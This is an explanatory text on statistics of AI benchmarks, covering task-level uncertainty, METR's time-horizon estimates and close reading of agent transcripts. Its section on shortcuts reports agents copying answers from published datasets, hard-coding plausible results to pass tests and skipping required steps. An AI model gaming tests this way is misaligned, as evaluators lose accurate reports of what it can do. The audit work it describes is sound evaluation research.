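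By comparison, an estimate of one task's score from 16 random items would typically be off by about 10 points for a model with a 50% success rate, and those items would provide no direct information about the other 111 tasks. Choosing items by information gained per token also reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000.

The savings depend on data from other models. In each trial, 55 models had already answered every item, and the method used 16 answers from the test model to place it among them. The 112 tasks were new only to the test model, since the method had already estimated the difficulty of their items from the other 55 models' answers. The method could not predict scores on a benchmark that no model had taken.

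Krumdick and colleagues also split the models at random rather than by release date, so a test model could have close relatives or successors among the 55. An evaluator testing a new model would have only older ones to learn from. The main analysis excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, though a preliminary check suggested the results apply to them too.

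In other studies, the relationships between tasks changed with the kind of system. When Shi and colleagues analyzed their eight models with a single shared scaffold, one component explained 73.7% of the variance. When they added the model developers' own scaffolds, a second component explained 10.1% of the variance and completely separated systems using the shared scaffold from those using the developers' own. A predictor trained only on the shared scaffold would have had no data about this difference. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and on the reasoning test MuSR correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. A predictor trained on one of these groups could be badly wrong about the other.

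The 7-point error is therefore an average over models much like those in the training data, not a confidence interval for a new kind of system. An evaluator can test the prediction by running random samples of items from some of the predicted tasks. Predicting a score instead of running the task also leaves analysts without a transcript to read.

### When one task decides the ranking

The earlier bootstrap example from *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* compared TGTree, a model trained on text with grammatical structure marked, with Pause-2, a control trained with meaningless extra tokens instead. TGTree came first in more resamples than Pause-2, but only when the battery included the reading test BoolQ. TGTree averaged 55.88% over the eleven tasks, against 55.80% for Pause-2, and this small lead came from BoolQ, where TGTree was 4.16 points ahead. Pause-2 led by an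 average of 0.33 points on the other ten tasks.

TGTree's advantage on BoolQ is unlikely to be luck, since its 95% interval runs from 2.0 to 6.3 points. More BoolQ questions would therefore not settle the overall ranking, which depends on whether the battery should include BoolQ and how much weight it gets. Inclusion and weighting also matter for MMLU and MMLU-Redux, which is a corrected subset of MMLU. Pause-2 scored higher on both, so the average partly counts the same advantage twice. A paired t interval for TGTree's overall lead, calculated from the eleven differences, runs from −1.4 to +1.6 points, so the order is already uncertain.

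Oh (2026), in *Position*, measures this kind of dependence with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of tasks whose removal cancels or reverses a lead, starting with the tasks where the leader's margin is largest. For TGTree and Pause-2, removing one task in eleven is enough, so the breakdown point is 9%. In the earlier invented example, system A leads system B by 30, 25, 20 and 15 points on its four best tasks out of eight. A stays ahead without the first two but loses its lead without the third, so the breakdown point is 3/8, or 38%. The confidence interval for A's lead nevertheless included zero. A high breakdown point shows that no single task decides the result, but it doesn't show that the lead would hold on new tasks.

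Oh also uses the *win rate*, the share of tasks on which the overall leader scores higher, and the *effect size*, the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks. A comparison counts as fragile if the breakdown point is at most 20%, the win rate at most 60% or the effect size at most 0.2. Among the top models on ten leaderboards, the share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% for the knowledge test MMLU to 75% for a time-series forecasting benchmark. Using absolute instead of squared errors lowered the forecasting benchmark's share to 62%, because squaring gives more influence to datasets with extreme errors.

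Oh argues from an experiment on MMLU that adding tasks does not solve the problem, since the share of fragile comparisons was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57. But this result is largely to be expected, because none of the three measures systematically rises or falls with the number of tasks. A model that wins on 55% of all possible tasks will tend to fail the 60% test however many tasks an evaluator runs.

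Statistical significance depends on the number of tasks. In Oh's data, a standard paired test found a significant difference in 75% of comparisons on MMLU, which has 57 subjects, but in only 9% and 7% on the two leaderboards with eight datasets. These leaderboards differ in other ways too, but sampling theory predicts a gap in this direction. More tasks can establish which model has the higher average, but that model may still not be better on most tasks.

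### Mean, median, interquartile mean and win rate

Some evaluators combine scores with a different rule to reduce the influence of any single task. The next table applies four rules to the published scores of TGTree and Pause-2. The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommended for reinforcement learning, here leaves out each model's two highest and two lowest scores. The last column gives the smallest and largest leads when each of the eleven tasks is dropped in turn.

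| Rule | TGTree's lead, all tasks | Without BoolQ | Range, leaving out any one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.08 | −0.33 | −0.33 to +0.42 |
| Median | +1.39 | +1.52 | +1.09 to +1.52 |
| Interquartile mean | +0.79 | +0.22 | +0.22 to +1.47 |
| Tasks won and lost | 5 to 5, one tie | 4 to 5, one tie | 4 to 5 up to 5 to 4 |

Dropping any one of four particular tasks changes which model has the highest mean score. The mean weights every task equally, so a large difference on one task can outweigh small differences on several others. With scores between 0 and 100, one task out of eleven can move a model's mean by up to about 9 points.

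TGTree has the higher median whichever task is dropped. But its lead of 1.39 points is the difference on CommonsenseQA, the middle task for both models, and that difference is not statistically significant. The median is stable here because it leaves out most of the results, so its stability doesn't strengthen the evidence for TGTree.

The interquartile mean also keeps TGTree ahead, but its range is wider than the mean's. It averages only seven of the eleven tasks, so each counts for more. It also removes the tasks with the highest and lowest scores, which need not be the ones where the models differ most. BoolQ stays in because both models score in the middle range on it. ARC-Easy, where Pause-2 leads by almost 3 points, drops out because both models score high on it. Applying the same rule to the differences between the models would limit the influence of unusual differences. The median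 difference is exactly zero, and −0.31 without BoolQ.

Counting wins gives each task one vote, so TGTree's large lead on BoolQ counts no more than its 0.79-point lead on WinoGrande. This protects against a single extreme result but gives noise more influence, because a lead of a tenth of a point on a small task counts as a full win. The win counts here are equal, so removing any task except the tied one gives one side the lead.

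These rules measure different things, and an evaluator who picks one after seeing the scores can often decide which model wins. For a small set of tasks, the mean with its leave-one-out range is usually the most informative choice because it uses every result and the range shows which tasks the lead depends on.

### Carrying task uncertainty into ranks

In a ranking, two models can be a whole place apart even when their scores barely differ. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, compute intervals for the ranks in two stages. On each task, they test every pair of models for a significant difference and correct for the number of tests. A model's best plausible rank on a task is one more than the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst plausible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. They then sort each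 model's best and worst ranks across all the tasks and remove a fixed share from each end.

The result is a *prediction interval* for the model's rank on one new task from the same population. It doesn't narrow on average as tasks are added, because a new task can be as unusual as any of the old ones. A wide interval often means the model is strong on some tasks and weak on others, which its average rank doesn't show.

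The method has two error rates, one for the tests within tasks and one for the cut across tasks, and the guaranteed coverage is 100% minus their sum. With N tasks, the error rate for the cut must be at least 2/(N + 1), or the interval includes every possible rank. An informative interval with guaranteed 95% coverage therefore requires at least 40 tasks. With eight tasks and a 5% error rate within tasks, the highest possible guarantee is about 73%. For TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, Neuhof and Benjamini chose rates of 5% and 50%, which guarantee only 45% coverage. Actual coverage can be higher than the guarantee.

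They also tested bootstrap intervals for ranks within a single task. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true rank about 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% when some were. Two equally good models share two places, so a correct interval has to include both. Chance usually puts one model ahead in the data, and most resamples can repeat that order. Intervals based on pairwise tests contained the true rank about 98% of the time even with ties.

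## How METR's time-horizon estimates lost precision as long tasks ran short

A battery can lose precision even if it keeps all its tasks. As AI systems improve, they pass almost all of the easier tasks, so only the harder ones still distinguish new systems from one another. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit, had this problem with its *time horizon*, a composite score that expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can do.

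### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, where length is the time a person needs to do the task. The agent usually finishes much faster.

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

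An agent attempts each task about six to eight times. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its estimates, language models and keyword searches then flag runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Several people review the flagged runs and change scores where necessary. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

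METR then fits a curve to the success rates. A March 2026 research note by Barry for METR gives the formula. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β was about 0.6. The curve gives it a 98% chance on a one-minute task, 91% at 15 minutes and 75% at two hours.

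The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks together counts four times as much as a single unrelated task. METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws families, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. The interval is therefore for the time horizon across the wider population of tasks that these were sampled from.

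Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. METR's page reports, for example, that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts were all passes or all failures, a figure from Nguyen and Fithian that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) also uses. If attempts at the same task were independent, the expected share would be about 60%.

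### How 228 tasks can carry the information of 17

In a logistic fit, a task's information about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This product is 0.25 for a task that the agent passes half the time and about 0.01 for one that it passes 99% of the time, so about 25 of the easier tasks provide as much information as one task at the 50% horizon.

METR also has to estimate the slope, which adds a second source of uncertainty. If each task counts as one independent result, the variance of the estimated horizon is approximately

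variance of ln h = (1/β²) × [ 1/W + (ln h − m)² / S ].

Here W is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks, m is the average log task length weighted by p(1 − p), and S is the sum of squared distances of the log lengths from m, with the same weights. The second term grows as the horizon moves away from the middle of the informative tasks, because the estimate then depends on extrapolating the curve.

Suppose a suite has 66 tasks of 10 seconds, 131 spread almost evenly over lengths of 2 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, and 31 tasks of 12 hours. This invented suite resembles METR's, which has 66 very short tasks and 31 of 8 hours or more. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives these results:

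| True horizon | Approximate 95% interval | Number of tasks at the horizon that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 minutes to 1.8 hours | 124 |
| 12 hours | 5 to 30 hours | 51 |
| 48 hours | 10 to 236 hours | 17 |

All three rows use the same suite, but for an agent with a 48-hour horizon it is only as informative as 17 well-chosen tasks. Similarity among tasks in the same family would lower these numbers further. Real intervals are also lopsided, because some bootstrap resamples contain few failures on long tasks, and the fitted curve then crosses 50% far beyond the longest task.

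### Doubling the number of long tasks

METR's first suite had 170 tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less. *How to game the METR plot*, an outside critique, counts only six tasks that take people between 2 and 4 hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Its author suspects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six because Anthropic had been cautious about teaching it to hack, in which case the fitted curve partly reflected Anthropic's safety policy.

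The January 2026 revision, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Upper end divided by lower end, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110, 1268] | 320 [170, 729] | 11.5, 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68, 281] | 214 [117, 480] | 4.1, 4.1 |
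| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 [4.0, 16.1] | 3.6 [1.6, 7.5] | 4.0, 4.7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 [2.5, 10.3] | 3.5 [1.6, 6.9] | 4.1, 4.3 |

On a log scale, the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed by 40%. The square-root rule predicts that it would narrow by 14% based on the increase in all tasks, or by 33% based on the increase in long ones, so the added long tasks probably account for most of the change. The intervals for GPT-5 and the two versions of GPT-4 did not narrow in relative terms. Those models were further from the long end of the suite, where METR had made its largest addition.

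The human data were weaker for the long tasks in the new suite. METR had measured human times for only 5 of these 31 tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 long tasks in the original suite.

### How the revision moved the estimates

When METR revised its task suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. GPT-5's new estimate lies inside its old interval, but GPT-4's falls just below its own. These shifts are large given how much the two suites overlap. METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, revising the description or human time for 53 of them, and added 73 new ones. An interval that allows for an entirely new sample of tasks should usually be much wider than needed to contain the shift from a partial revision.

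METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimated horizons of older models went down and those of newer models went up. The new figure is within the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR notes that this comparison is too lenient, since the interval allows for every task being replaced. The two estimates also use somewhat different sets of models.

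METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, a "natural consequence" of having no rigid selection criteria. The bootstrap does not account for such a shift.

METR also switched to new software for running the agents, but this accounts for a relatively small part of the changes. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software on the old tasks, but three models had almost the same horizons with either software on the new suite.

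### Claude Opus 4.6 and the March correction

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite. METR first estimated the horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching 98 hours, according to the newsletter Natural20. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had penalized steep slopes and made every fitted curve too shallow. Strong models' results come mostly from tasks shorter than their horizon, so a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

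*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee, gives the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes entirely from extrapolating the curve. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally and writes that different levels of ability have become very hard to tell apart in this range.

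A few tasks strongly affected the estimate for Opus 4.6. About 15% of the suite is public, and Barry recomputed the horizons without those tasks in case models had trained on them. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and its success rate on three others was at least 86%, up from 50% or less for Opus 4.5.

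Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate. Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimization problems, which make up RE-Bench. Barry takes the result to show how much a few tasks can move a horizon. The interval already allows for chance in the choice of tasks, and 7 hours 11 minutes lies well inside it.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early estimate for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

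### Errors in the human times

The bootstrap treats each task's human time as exact. Barry compared repeated human attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, 80% fall within a factor of four.

Random errors in the human times tend to raise the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. Barry tried two corrections. Capping all human times at 8 hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The other method, *simulation-extrapolation*, adds more noise to the human times in steps, measures how the horizon changes, and extends that relationship back to zero noise. It lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry has little confidence in the exact figure, because the same amount of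 added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect and raises the horizons. METR leaves these attempts out, although a person who gave up after five hours has shown that the task can take more than five hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis from the end of November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa had defended leaving them out in an earlier note for METR, writing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The right size for the correction therefore depends on how many attempts failed because the task was hard.

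ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in human times, which made the intervals 14% wider. If this error is independent of the error from the choice of tasks, it adds about 30% to the variance, so the choice of tasks remains the larger source. A systematic error in the human times could have a larger effect. If METR's contractors were all faster or all slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

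### Errors in the curve

The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If it predicts 99.9% success on a group of short tasks and the agent manages only 90%, the fit becomes shallower everywhere and the 50% point moves to longer tasks. When Barry altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

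Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates, including curves that fall more gradually and methods that assume no formula. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it gives a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds noise that outweighs its benefit.

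In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned another part of the formula, the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. They fitted one flexible curve relating the two for all 26 AI models in their data. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but increases almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

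Nguyen and Fithian also fitted an item-response model in which each task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on its length and family. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's. The flat stretch may also help explain why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much in January. Where tasks of very different lengths are about equally hard, a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in the horizon.

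### Whether long tasks get easier on the way

Some analysts have tried to infer more than a time horizon from the curve. Success falls more slowly at long durations than it would if an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute. From this, Ord concluded in a later analysis that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

Zhao shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose an agent's chance of surviving each hour is constant within every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Average success falls by 27% in the first hour, but by only 30% over the eight hours from hour 8 to hour 16, because the agent has already failed almost all of the hard tasks by then. The average risk of failure per hour declines, although the risk is constant within each task. Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve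 with a slope β of 1 or less, including the one for Opus 4.6, can arise from a mixture of constant-risk tasks.

Repeated runs can help show how much tasks differ in difficulty. If they differ greatly, an agent that passes a task once will usually pass it again, so the share of tasks passed twice in a row stays close to the single-run success rate. But using this to measure how the risk of failure changes within a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a short or a long series of steps. In every experiment, accuracy on the steps common to both was lower in the longer version. Much of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt. The tasks were generated, so the size of the effect on METR's suite is unknown.

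### What METR claims for the measure

In the note, Kwa agrees with many of the criticisms. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at the time, and Kwa wrote that the true value could just as well be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Paired comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but Kwa still sees no point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. Measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. The Wilson interval gives the same order of magnitude, since it still includes a failure rate of about 1% when a model passes all 300 of 300 independent tasks.

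According to Kwa, METR deliberately kept the suite small because building tasks and timing people on them is very expensive, and it preferred quality to quantity. The main aim was to measure the long-run trend, for which large errors in single horizons are tolerable. The horizon doubled about 14 times between GPT-2's few seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so a factor-of-two error at one end changes the average doubling time by only about 7%. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis supports this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

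The defense is weaker for recent trends. There were only about six doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and the January revision changed the doubling time for that period by a fifth while leaving the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. Errors that grow with task length are also a concern. Kwa, crediting a colleague, Tom Cunningham, notes that human times for most long tasks are estimated rather than measured, so a systematic error in the estimates could create or hide an acceleration. ErnestScribbler similarly suggests that METR's more skilled contractors may have attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

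### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on November 20, 2026, is an update on public models' ability to help with AI research. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

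The longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate the curve. But the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal reports. If researchers' estimates are still as noisy as Barry found, METR has reduced its sampling error somewhat but added error that a bootstrap over tasks does not capture. Each human attempt at a week-long task takes a professional a week, so measured times will probably remain rare at this length.

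METR also added a few open-ended tasks that people have to judge. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, explains why. Developers train models heavily on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and it is unclear how far the gains carry over to work such as choosing a research direction.

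An outside comparison suggests that the gap may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the extrapolated horizons from another index of AI capabilities, so the ratios reflect that conversion as well as METR's measurements. Even so, the ratios are far larger than any of the sampling errors above. Kwa had already warned that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

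In one of the new judged tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Still, the staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are too few such tasks to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is especially hard to quantify.

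## What close study of a few tasks can and cannot show

Analyzing individual tasks can show what happened in particular runs, and often why, but it is a poor guide to how often the same thing would happen on other tasks.

### How an analyst studies a task

The analyst begins with the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some in full and choosing others for what they might reveal, such as those from tasks with mixed results across repeated runs, runs that hit a token limit, and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. They treat this reading as a source of hypotheses, not as rigorous evidence.

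The next step is to turn impressions into written categories. In the Airline part of τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Kirgis and colleagues wrote a rule that a failed run is the benchmark's fault only if the agent obeyed the airline's policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and the best explanation for the failure is a faulty answer key or an ambiguous request. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate websites and desktop software. It first separates the agents' failures from scoring errors and broken tasks, then classifies each agent failure by the earliest mistake that doomed the run. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. The paper classes such repetition as a planning failure if the agent had no other strategy, and as a feedback failure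 if it had a workable plan but didn't notice that the click did nothing.

Analysts can check a scorer by giving it answers whose quality they already know. *Veritas* (2026) deleted one block of changes from each correct repair for tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. On 36 of 106 tasks, the official scorer still gave an incomplete repair full marks. On MCP-Atlas, where a language model grades the answers, the grader changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

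Human attempts show whether people can solve a task and provide a baseline for interpreting scores. In RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, human experts and AI agents worked on the same seven machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, so a comparison at only one time limit would have been misleading.

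Finally, the analyst can test an explanation for a failure by changing one feature of the task and running it again. Kirgis and colleagues describe how researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Without such an experiment, the analyst can often only guess why a failure occurred.

### Shortcuts, broken tasks and faulty tools

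In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for specific behaviors. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the answer itself in the published dataset or in a paper. Agents also wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass tests.

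In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. These obstacles may not have caused all of the failures, because agents often recover from them. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run, including the successful ones, had a failed tool call. Kapoor and colleagues also report that agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. They conclude that checking raises the chance of success, but the transcripts show only a correlation. An agent may have more opportunity to check its work on an easy task.

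*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports more shortcuts in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. One task told the agent to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting plot. The labels were also in the plotting code, so the agent read them there without running the programs.

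Scorers also mark successful runs as failures. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate ranged from 5 of 23 runs on WebArena to none of 24 on WorkArena, but these samples are small. The Wilson interval for WorkArena's error rate extends to 14%.

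Kirgis and colleagues judged half of the 50 τ-bench Airline tasks to be flawed. Nine answer keys conflicted with the airline's policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark's usual score estimates how often an agent would pass a task five times in a row. Averaged over 13 agents, this score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies 1.6% on the flawed ones.

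This correction could hardly have lowered the scores, because Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost no agent passed and applied their rule only to failed runs. Dong and colleagues also studied only failures. Neither audit would have found a shortcut that the scorer had counted as a success, so neither can show whether a benchmark's scores are too low overall.

A fault in the software around a model can also reverse a conclusion about it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models on the same airline benchmark with two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader, which ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general scaffold often stopped without formally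 ending the conversation, so the benchmark graded only 51% of its runs and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded all the runs from the saved records, the scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, the pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%, but the agent had made the required change in each of the 23 newly passed runs. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the fault and added warnings beside the old scores. Adding more tasks would not have exposed the fault, because the grader would have skipped about half of their runs too.

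Broader audits suggest that such defects are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of them, from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. That audit was automated, and automated reviewers often flag tasks that are not flawed. The language model GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks as flawed, but Kirgis and colleagues agreed with only 23 of its flags. For ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed.

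### Thousands of sub-scores in a few tasks

Some benchmarks divide each large task into many graded parts, so that readers can trace a low score to the parts that went wrong. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped write the grading rubrics, which contain 8,316 items, or about 416 per paper. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 100 research tasks, each a grid of eight questions about eight companies or similar entities, which makes 6,400 separately scored cells.

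The table shows how precisely each benchmark's average score would estimate the average for the task population if task scores had a standard deviation of 20 points on every benchmark. The actual standard deviations may differ.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Graded parts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | 7 | ±18 points |
| PaperBench | 20 | 8,316 | ±9 points |
| DeepWeb-Bench | 100 | 6,400 | ±4 points |

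PaperBench has more graded parts than DeepWeb-Bench but a wider interval, because the parts of one task tend to succeed or fail together. An agent whose code for a paper does not run can lose every item that depends on the results. In DeepWeb-Bench, many cells depend on the same evidence, so an agent that misreads one annual report can get several answers wrong. A task's subject matter also affects its whole grid. The nine models averaged 14.7% on the task about mortgage investment trusts and 83.1% on the one about luxury goods.

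If 16% of the variance in cell scores lay between tasks, as in the running example, the 6,400 cells would give about as much information as 580 independent ones. If half the variance lay between tasks, that number would fall to about 200. Xie and colleagues give no confidence intervals in their main results, where GPT-5.5 scores 33.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 31.8%. With 100 tasks, that lead is statistically significant only if the gap between the two models' scores on each task has a standard deviation below about 7.7 points. The models also ran in different scaffolds, so the lead may not be due to the models alone.

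The cells are more useful for diagnosis. Two annotators classified 500 failed cells. Among the four strongest models, the most common fault was combining correct figures incorrectly (31%). Among the other five, it was giving a precise number that the evidence did not support (38%).

Close reading can also expose problems in the answer key. One cell asks for the carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle, and the key accepts 35,000 to 42,000 yuan. Xie and colleagues write that GPT-5.5 found the right inputs but applied the profit margin to the whole company's revenue instead of the car division's, which made its answer 34% too low. Their printed figures do not support this account. Using the car division's revenue, as they recommend, gives about 28,500 yuan, which is outside the accepted range, while using the whole company's revenue gives about 36,800, which is inside it. Either the key or some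 of the printed inputs must be wrong.

### What equal averages can hide

An average score may not show how a system fails, even on a single task. The two reasoning tasks that NIST compared had nearly equal average scores, but the models were more consistent from run to run on one of them.

Two invented extreme cases show why this matters. On one task of 100 questions, a model always answers the same 83 correctly and always misses the other 17. On another, it has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly. It averages 83% on both, but the share of questions it gets right five times in a row is 83% on the first task and only 39% on the second. An analyst can look for a common cause among the 17 questions the model always misses, but the second task has no such group. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents and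 recommends repeated runs, because a single run per task cannot separate the two patterns. The research behind the comment used five runs.

NIST's estimates of question difficulty can also help an analyst choose what to study. Among the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, those on chemistry were particularly difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, so an evaluator who picks "hard" tasks by such labels may miss the ones that are hard for models.

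### One success, a rate and a ranking

A single verified success is enough to show that a system can do a task. Verification means ruling out shortcuts, human help and scoring errors, and stating exactly what the system did. In one cybersecurity task that Mohl and colleagues examined, a model passed by using a secret key it apparently remembered from its training data. The run shows the model can exploit a publicly known weakness, but not that it can discover a new one.

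One success is very weak evidence of a system's success rate. By the Clopper-Pearson method, one success in one attempt is compatible with any rate above 2.5%. Failures are even weaker evidence that a system cannot do something. After five failures in five attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 52%, and a refusal or a missing tool may have caused the failures.

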